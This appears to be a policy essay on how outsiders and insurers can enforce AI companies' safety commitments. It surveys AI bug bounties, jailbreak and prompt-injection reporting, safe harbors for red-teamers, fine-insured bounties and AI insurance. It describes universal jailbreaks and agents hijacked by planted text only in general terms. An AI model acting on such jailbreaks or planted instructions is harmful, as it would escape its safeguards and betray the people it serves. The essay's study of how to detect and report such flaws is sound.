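Outsiders can look for faults in a company's models without waiting for an employee to speak up, and AI companies pay some of them to do it. A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a fault to the company responsible instead of exploiting it. The company first publishes the scope, a list of the kinds of fault it will pay for. A tester who finds one sends a report detailed enough for the company's staff to reproduce it. The staff judge the report, pay the tester if they accept it, and decide whether to fix the fault.

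The company controls every stage of a bug bounty except the search for faults. Under its rules on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a fault, and offers $100, at its discretion, for a report that only leads it to document a risk. A tester will find it hard to sue for a payment that the company has reserved the right to refuse, even though a bounty looks a little like the reward that Louisa Carlill won in court.

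### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

Bounties come from software security, and AI companies were slow to extend them to safety. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. This reasoning has some merit, since a login page that lets in strangers has an error in its code, while a model that sometimes gives dangerous advice may need retraining. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no tech company yet had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

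All three companies now pay for some safety faults.

| Program | What it pays for | Maximum reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Flaws in software such as ChatGPT and Codex | $172,000 with bonuses | Under the 2023 rules, only with OpenAI's permission |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, ways around account bans | $7,500 | Same basic rules as the security program |
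| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google AI | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of private data, theft of a model | $20,000 | Google asks for reasonable notice first |

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many topics. The security figure comes from Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), and the safety figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the amounts for Anthropic and Google.

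Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and neither does OpenAI's public safety program. Only the private programs do, and testers have to apply to join them. OpenAI (2026) doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. If a specialist's time is worth $150 an hour and the work takes 40 hours, she needs a 12% chance of winning $50,000 to break even. Many people will do it for the reputation or out of concern, but the money alone won't attract someone who thinks her chances are lower than that.

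OpenAI's security program rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The forum post found that the safety program had rewarded only six, with recent rewards averaging $250. Its author thinks the most likely explanation for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may be interpreting the program's scope narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

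The post also criticizes OpenAI's (2026) rule that an attack in which planted text hijacks somebody's AI agent must work at least half the time to earn a reward. Engineers do need to reproduce a fault before they can fix it, and OpenAI's detailed rules leave some room for less reliable attacks with serious effects. But an attack that works 5% of the time would still hijack about 500 of every 10,000 agents that read the text.

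### Why bounties miss the skipped test

None of these programs would pay someone for discovering the skipped test, because they reward people for finding faults in products, and a cancelled laboratory appointment isn't one. A company has good reason to pay strangers to find flaws it wants to fix, but much less reason to pay them to prove that its executives broke a promise.

Outsiders would also struggle to find the evidence. A model that passed a laboratory's tests looks the same to users as an untested one. A tester who found that a model readily helped with weapons might suspect that the laboratory had skipped the test, but it could have run the test and missed the problem.

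Suppose she found this through a private bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. Under similar terms, the company in the skipped-test example could pay her $50,000 without its customers ever hearing what she found. Keeping the method secret is sensible, since publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be reckless. It is harder to justify hiding that somebody succeeded, when they did, and whether the company has fixed the problem.

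### Legal risks and safe harbors

A tester who works outside a bounty program takes more risk. Much safety testing means trying to make a model do things that the company's usage policy forbids, so the company could ban her or sue her for breach of contract. It might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under that law for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Bans are probably the bigger problem in practice, because a banned tester loses the access she needs to finish her work.

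Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. Companies can reasonably object that criminals would call themselves researchers. To address this, the paper proposes letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving people whose accounts are suspended a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting safe harbors.

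A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI also needs a shared system for reporting flaws. They proposed a standard report form, company programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a coordination center to pass each report to everyone it concerns. The center matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others. A tester who tells only OpenAI may leave the same flaw unfixed in Google's models, and she may not know whom to contact at a dozen smaller developers.

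Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's safety program is open to the public and accepts reports of some faults that its security program would reject. Anthropic opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks in 2025, though it didn't promise to pay for them. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which protects testers only at companies that choose to adopt it. OpenAI treats research that follows its disclosure rules as authorized, but this gives little protection to people testing for jailbreaks that the public program excludes.

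Shared reporting has made less progress. Software flaws get public identification numbers, called CVEs, so that anyone who uses a product can check whether a flaw affects them. OpenAI assigns these numbers to flaws in its software, but its policy leaves out model safety flaws, so customers have no equivalent list to check before building a product on a model.

Even a complete safe harbor would replace only part of the skipped test, because volunteers could examine the model only after its release. The laboratory would have examined it earlier, when the company could still have fixed a problem before the public was exposed to it.

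### Reports that don't lead to repairs

Anthropic also uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, and keeps a public ledger of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some of the flaws may have been minor or fixed without anyone updating the ledger. Many maintainers are also volunteers and can't repair thousands of flaws. But none of the maintainers had a legal duty to act on a report, and AI companies have no legal duty to act on reports from testers either.

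Security researchers usually deal with this by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The threat of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. Testers under a confidentiality agreement can't make that threat. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that OpenAI's 2023 security rules also told testers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorized release.

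OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it reports flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish a flaw without the other company's consent. OpenAI has since tried to make its reports easier to handle, with a five-stage plan that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026).

Governments can apply stronger pressure than testers can. In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's models prompted the United States to impose export controls. By July Anthropic had added a filter to Claude Fable 5 that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic might have fixed the problem anyway, but the export controls gave it a much stronger reason to act quickly than a bounty report would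 have.

### The cost of checking reports

Bounties also attract people who hope to be paid without finding a real flaw, and AI lets them write convincing reports with almost no effort. The volunteers behind curl, a tool that moves data across the internet and is built into billions of devices, had paid over $100,000 for 87 real vulnerabilities since 2019, but in 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine. If each report took two hours to check, the team would have spent at least 40 hours for every real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive for bad reports.

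AI was only part of the problem. A few months earlier, Stenberg had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in curl. The trouble was that volunteers had to spend hours checking a bad report that its author could send with almost no effort. Richer organizations have the same difficulty. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

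A private bug bounty reduces bad reports by admitting only testers with a track record, but it also keeps out capable newcomers and gives the company more control over who examines its products. A small refundable deposit for each report might work better, although it would discourage people who report faults as a favor.

### Bounties from a public body

A government or foundation could pay testers directly, so they wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. *AI Safety Bounties*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends that a third party define which abilities would be dangerous and reward anyone who shows that a model has them. It estimates that a well-funded trial would cost up to $500,000, or 1% of what the company in the skipped-test example saved.

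The third party would decide what counts as dangerous, and it could publish the result. If it found that the untested model gave real help with a biological weapon, regulators and customers would have a reason to ask what the outside laboratory had found. The company would then have to admit that there was no laboratory report, or lie about it. A public bounty could therefore expose the broken promise, but only if the model turned out to be dangerous.

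The post reports that ordinary software bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, but that the closest AI equivalent it examined had produced relatively few useful examples compared with other kinds of testing. It also warns that as models improve, the risks of inviting many people to search for dangerous abilities may outweigh the benefits, because the searchers could cause accidents or spread what they learn. A public body could limit these risks by vetting testers and giving them a secure place to work, but it would still need a safe harbor from the company or a law that required one.

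### Fine-insured bounties

A more radical proposal is the fine-insured bounty, in which the law sets a large fine for an offence and uses it to pay the first person who proves the offence. Potential offenders buy insurance that guarantees payment of the fine. The economist Robin Hanson described the system for crime in general in "Privately Enforced & Punished Crime", and *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied it to AI development. Hanson's system resembles the private enforcement that Becker and Stigler proposed, but adds an insurer.

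Suppose a law applied this to the skipped-test example, with a fine of $110 million. A bounty of $12 million would come out of the fine, and the other $98 million would go to the public. An employee who reported the company would lose an average of $3 million in unvested shares and spend $2 million on a suit. With a 50% chance of winning, the bounty would be worth an average of $6 million to her, which is $1 million more than reporting would cost her. She would also have to hurry, because a colleague might claim the bounty first.

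If this raised the chance that each of the ten employees who know would report to 30%, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

If half of the cases succeeded, the company would face a 49% chance of paying the fine. Its expected cost would be about $53 million, slightly more than the $50 million it saved. At the original 10% chance of detection, the fine would have had to exceed $500 million to outweigh the savings.

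The insurer makes sure the fine can be paid and monitors the company. The website Extinction Bounties, which promotes the idea, gives an example in which an insurer can afford to cover a $1,000 fine for $10 a year only if fewer than 1% of its customers commit the offence. An insurer that saw a 5% chance each year of having to pay the $110 million fine would need to charge at least $5.5 million a year. If letting an inspector confirm every test before release cut that chance to 0.5%, the premium could fall to $550,000, saving the company almost $5 million a year.

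Insurers collect premiums even when every company runs its tests, so they can keep paying for inspections. This partly answers Polinsky's objection to enforcement for profit, that successful enforcers run out of offenders to fine.

But insurance can also undo the deterrence. If the insurer paid the whole fine and couldn't recover it, the company would keep the $50 million and perhaps pay a higher premium the following year. The insurer must therefore be able to reclaim the fine from the company, so the policy serves more to guarantee the finder's payment than to protect the company. If the offender still can't pay, Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests jail, which could deter an individual but can't be imposed on a corporation.

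Paying out the whole fine as a bounty would invite the kind of collusion Beri and Baker warn about, because a friend could report the company and hand the money back. With a $12 million bounty, the company would still lose $98 million.

### False accusation, entrapment and surveillance

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects among the drawbacks. False accusations would probably be manageable for a promise as definite as the outside test. An accuser with a 2% chance of fooling a court could expect $240,000 from a trial that costs $2 million, so she wouldn't want to go to trial. She might still file a cheap complaint in the hope that the company would pay her to drop it. An honest company could answer her by producing the laboratory's report, and the law could require a judge to approve any settlement. Accusations about vague promises would be much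 harder to dismiss. If the offence were "failing to take safety seriously", almost any company could face a claim, and insurers would charge all of them for that risk.

Entrapment is a more awkward problem. The employee responsible for booking the laboratory could secretly not book it, wait for the release and collect $12 million. American courts generally allow the defence of entrapment only when a government agent induced the offence, so it wouldn't help a company that a private bounty hunter had set up. The law would have to deny the bounty to anyone who caused the breach. It should also reduce the fine for a company deceived by its own employee, though executives would then be tempted to blame a junior colleague for a test they had cancelled themselves.

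The danger of surveillance depends on the offence. The LessWrong post is about deterring AI development itself, which people might do in private on their own computers, so bounty hunters would have a reason to spy on researchers, their friends and their electricity use. The post suggests that high enough bounties could lead people to bring outsiders into a state that pays the bounties, which could amount to a reward for kidnapping.

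Enforcing a company's published promises requires far less spying, because there are few suspects and the evidence is mostly business records. But a $12 million bounty might tempt employees to copy private messages or competitors to plant staff inside the company. An insurer might also demand to read everything its client's engineers write. A law could bar payment for illegally obtained evidence and limit the insurer's inspections to testing records.

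## Insurers

An insurer can enforce a safety commitment without going to court, because it decides whether to cover a company's accidents and on what terms. Before selling a policy, it can ask how the company tests its models and charge more if the answers are worrying. It can write precautions into the policy, send inspectors, and refuse to renew. After an accident, it can deny the claim if the company broke the policy's terms or lied on its application.

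Insurers have a financial reason to reduce risk. LawAI explains that doing so lets an insurer lower its premiums and win more customers, and that an insurer benefits directly from preventing accidents under policies it has already sold. American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades, as Allen noted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

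This works only if the company is liable for the harm, since otherwise it has nothing to insure. The company must also need the cover, either because the law or its customers require it or because it couldn't pay for an accident itself. It must be unable to hide its conduct from the insurer, and the insurer must be able to judge how much a precaution reduces the risk. In the skipped-test example, the company can't hide much if the insurer asks for the laboratory's report. Judging the risk is harder, because nobody has years of accident records for models with and without outside tests.

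### What the test is worth to an insurer

Suppose the company has a policy that would pay for a $1 billion loss, and the outside test would cut the yearly chance of that loss from 1% to 0.5%. The fair premium, which just covers the expected loss, would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Skipping the test saves the company $50 million, so it would rather pay the extra $5 million in premiums. The possible loss would have to be $10 billion for the difference in premiums to match that saving.

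The company could also falsely tell the insurer that it had run the test, and pay a premium of only $5 million. If the insurer discovered the lie after an accident and denied the claim, the company would pay the $1 billion itself. A 1% chance of that costs $10 million on average. Lying therefore costs more than paying the higher premium, but skipping the test is still much cheaper than running it. Denying the claim could also leave victims with nothing if the company went bankrupt. A law could prevent this by making the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from the company.

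Refusing cover would matter much more than raising the price if the law made cover compulsory. Suppose the company earned $600 million a year from its models and couldn't sell any of them without insurance. If it had to stop selling for the two months that the test takes, it would lose $100 million in revenue, twice what it saved. But the insurer would need to act before the release, and policies usually last a year. The policy should therefore require the company to submit the laboratory's report before each new model goes on sale, not just at renewal.

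An insurer won't always insist on the test. If it expects $10 million in claims from the untested model and $5 million from the tested one, it can charge those amounts and expect to break even either way. It has a reason to insist if it can't tell how dangerous the untested model is, if a large claim could ruin it, or if the law requires it to.

### Trout's case for insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues in detail for using insurers to regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

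The standard objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. Trout accepts this and asks when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. For that to happen, something must already be making companies less careful than they should be, and insurers must be willing and able to correct it.

Bankruptcy limits what companies can lose, which is one reason they are careless. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that, but many AI startups could not. Trout previously treated this limit on losses as the industry's main problem, but now thinks other pressures matter at least as much. Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion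 in cash in case of an accident.

The other pressures include competition for customers and startup founders' overconfidence. Safety research is also expensive, and competitors can copy the results. One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, so each company bears only part of the reputational damage its carelessness causes.

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare disasters that hurt people other than an AI company's customers. Customers notice smaller faults, such as made-up facts, so companies already compete to fix them. Insurers have long experience with disasters and gain nothing if one developer beats another to market. The argument is plausible, but Trout relies mostly on economic theory and comparisons with other industries, and doesn't estimate how many AI accidents insurance would prevent.

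### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is Trout's most important comparison. In the 1940s and early 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, clarified who was liable for an accident, and committed the government to help cover losses above what insurers would pay. Insurers then pooled their money in a single organization, American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and charges more to insure those that do badly. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the federal regulator.

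Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992, a study of actual accidents and near misses found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate. This is encouraging for AI, because the insurers had very few accidents to learn from.

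But American Nuclear Insurers already covered the industry in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Trout concedes that this supports the sceptics, although nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the insurers.

After Three Mile Island, the plant owners realised that one company's mistake could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A plant owner must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the mutual, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. In one case, the institute gave the federal regulator damaging information about a plant owner, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Trout regards this system as unusually successful, though the insurers and inspectors weren't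 solely responsible, because the regulator could close a plant.

The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. American power companies of that period were mostly local monopolies, so a utility could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. An AI company that delays a model for two months might lose customers to its competitors.

### Cyber insurance and other fields

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is a closer match for AI because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires staff to confirm their identity a second way when they log in. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers' questionnaires and discounts have improved security across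 whole industries.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less impressed by insurers. As Trout reports, they found that cyber insurers struggle to tell which customers are secure, so they base premiums mostly on factors like a company's size and industry. They also found that insurers hire lawyers who help companies hide damaging information after a breach, which protects the company in court but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. An AI insurer might similarly advise a company not to commission an outside test, in case victims later used a bad result against it.

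Cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, insurers' claims and legal costs came to only about 32% of premiums. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers price the overall risk well, but it is weak evidence that they make anyone safer, because an insurer can also profit by charging enough and refusing to cover the worst disasters.

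Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk in other fields. One study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, and insurers have reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks. But insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, and insurers that cover workplace discrimination have mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. Insurers seem to do best when a few large customers share one serious danger that inspectors can check. Frontier AI developers whose models undergo outside testing fit that description fairly well.

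Insurers also won't ask a company to prevent a kind of AI accident they have never considered. They have missed large risks before. Until the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Governments and investors hadn't foreseen the attacks either.

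### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Trout argues that AI companies won't voluntarily buy enough insurance against disasters, because overconfident founders don't think they need it and companies racing their competitors don't want to pay for it. The paper compares a weak insurance law with a stronger one.

| | Weak law | Trout's preferred law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
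| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the main dangers, such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Insuring yourself | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's finances | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best |

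The ban on companies insuring themselves is important because many large corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive gives the parent a policy to show a regulator, but the captive's managers work for the company they are supposed to restrain. In the skipped-test example, a captive would probably not refuse to cover a model that its parent wanted to release.

The high minimum forces an insurer to study the danger in advance. An insurer can sell a $100 million policy, see what goes wrong and adjust its prices later, but it can't do that with $2 billion at stake. Insurers may, however, decline to sell such large policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, and hardly any to go much beyond $500 million.

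Trout's solution is to encourage the developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool of ordinary insurers if they don't. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they all gain from cheap ways to prevent accidents. It could also borrow engineers from the AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Trout thinks a government-approved mutual could protect its members from antitrust trouble over shared safety practices. That would be useful now that chatbot subscribers have sued four developers, in a case filed in September 2026.

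A mutual could also be too lenient, because its members would all save money if it dropped the outside test. Trout's safeguard is the high financial rating, which should help the insurer resist pressure from AI companies to charge too little. Sharing the cost of disasters may not make members strict with one another. From 1975, American law made nuclear plant owners help pay for one another's largest accidents, but the owners didn't form a mutual or police one another effectively until Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation.

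### What insurers cover in 2026

Most of the insurance industry is moving away from covering AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, has introduced three optional AI clauses for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. One clause excludes injuries and damage arising from generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were showing more interest in these clauses.

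Allen counts more than 60 insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI in 2026, and says regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it could refuse a claim just because the person suing mentioned AI. Not every insurer that asks for an exclusion will use it. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested.

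Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so nobody can be sure what they cover until a court decides. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 55 AI dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers now explicitly cover some AI losses, exclude others, and leave it unclear whether many others are covered. The paper relied on what insurers say in public, including in advertising, so it probably overstates how much insurers would actually pay.

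A few insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against models whose performance gets worse over time, and Armilla covers errors such as false answers. Some also set standards. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they manage AI. Trout's employer sells insurance alongside its own safety standard for AI agents.

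These policies resemble the kind of enforcement that safety commitments need, but they are small and mostly cover ordinary product failures. According to Allen, they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. If the outside test cut the yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 1% to 0.5%, the fair premium would fall by only $250,000.

The leading AI companies can't buy as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks, though the figure is disputed. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors'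 money to cover future claims. That may make financial sense, but a company that pays its own claims has no insurer asking about its safety tests.

### Losses larger than any policy

An insurer cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose an AI disaster would cause $100 billion of damage and the developer has $2 billion of insurance. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save the insurer $10 million a year on average and society as a whole $500 million. If the precaution cost $50 million a year, the insurer wouldn't demand it, even though it would be well worth having.

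Trout thinks this matters less than it seems, because an insurer that could lose $2 billion would already demand most of the useful precautions. That is probably true of cheap precautions, such as checking that a laboratory report exists, but less likely for expensive ones, such as delaying a model for six months.

AI also threatens the way insurers spread risk. They can pay for one customer's fire because their other customers usually don't have fires at the same time. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single fault could harm them all at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem that AI creates for insurers.

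Governments can cover losses too large for insurers. The United States did this for terrorism after the 2001 attacks, and Allen recommends something similar for AI. But if the government covered the worst disasters for free, AI companies would have even less reason to prevent them. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk. This would work somewhat like a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. Such a premium could make sense even for human extinction, which no insurance policy could compensate, but somebody would have to estimate the probability.

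### Competition between insurers

Competition among insurers can weaken safety conditions. Suppose one insurer offers the company in the skipped-test example a policy for $5 million if it runs the test, and another offers to cover the untested model for $30 million, three times the fair price. The test costs $50 million, so the first offer costs the company $55 million in total, and it saves $25 million by taking the second. The lenient insurer also makes a large profit, while all the extra risk falls on the public and on anyone whose losses exceed the policy.

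Insurers can also compete by charging too little. In a new market, an insurer may accept losses for a few years to win customers and collect data on accidents. If it spends money on safety research, its rivals can use the results and offer the same customers a lower price.

A single insurer, such as the mutual that Trout proposes, avoids these problems but creates others. Courts consider industry custom in negligence cases, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping customary precautions modest, because its customers will then rarely count as negligent. Strict liability would remove this incentive.

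A single insurer would also have great power over its customers. If insurance were compulsory, the insurer could put an AI company out of business by refusing to cover it. Allen notes that insurers aren't democratically accountable and don't have to weigh the public interest. A law could address both problems by setting a few minimum conditions, including the outside test, and letting companies appeal unreasonable refusals to a public official.

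### Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, would give companies a different reason to submit to private checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private organizations to certify that AI developers meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part. If a developer were certified, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models couldn't bring certain lawsuits against it. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, because nobody yet knows which safety rules work best and private organizations may be able to change their rules faster than legislators can.

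In the skipped-test example, a certifier could require the laboratory's report and withdraw the company's certificate if the company didn't provide it, which would end the company's protection from lawsuits. If the whole 1% chance of a $1 billion loss came from misuse, that protection would be worth $10 million a year to a company with an untested model. The company would save more by skipping the test and giving up the certificate. The proposal would work better for companies that expect very large claims, or whose customers insist on a certificate.

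Victims would bear some of the losses. If a criminal used a certified model to empty a woman's bank account, she could still sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find, but probably not the developer. This may be a fair exchange only if certification prevents many such crimes.

Critics can reasonably object that developers would shop around for the most lenient certifier, as they might for auditors under Illinois's law. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments and could hire another agency if they disliked the grade. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. A certifier would also have less to lose from an accident than an insurer, which has to pay the claim.

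Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and relies partly on the government to prevent it by overseeing the certifiers. The government could, for example, cancel the legal protection of every developer that a careless certifier had approved, which would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation. It could also make certifiers pay for part of any damage caused by a model they had wrongly approved. A certifier would then have much the same reason as an insurer to ask for the laboratory's report.
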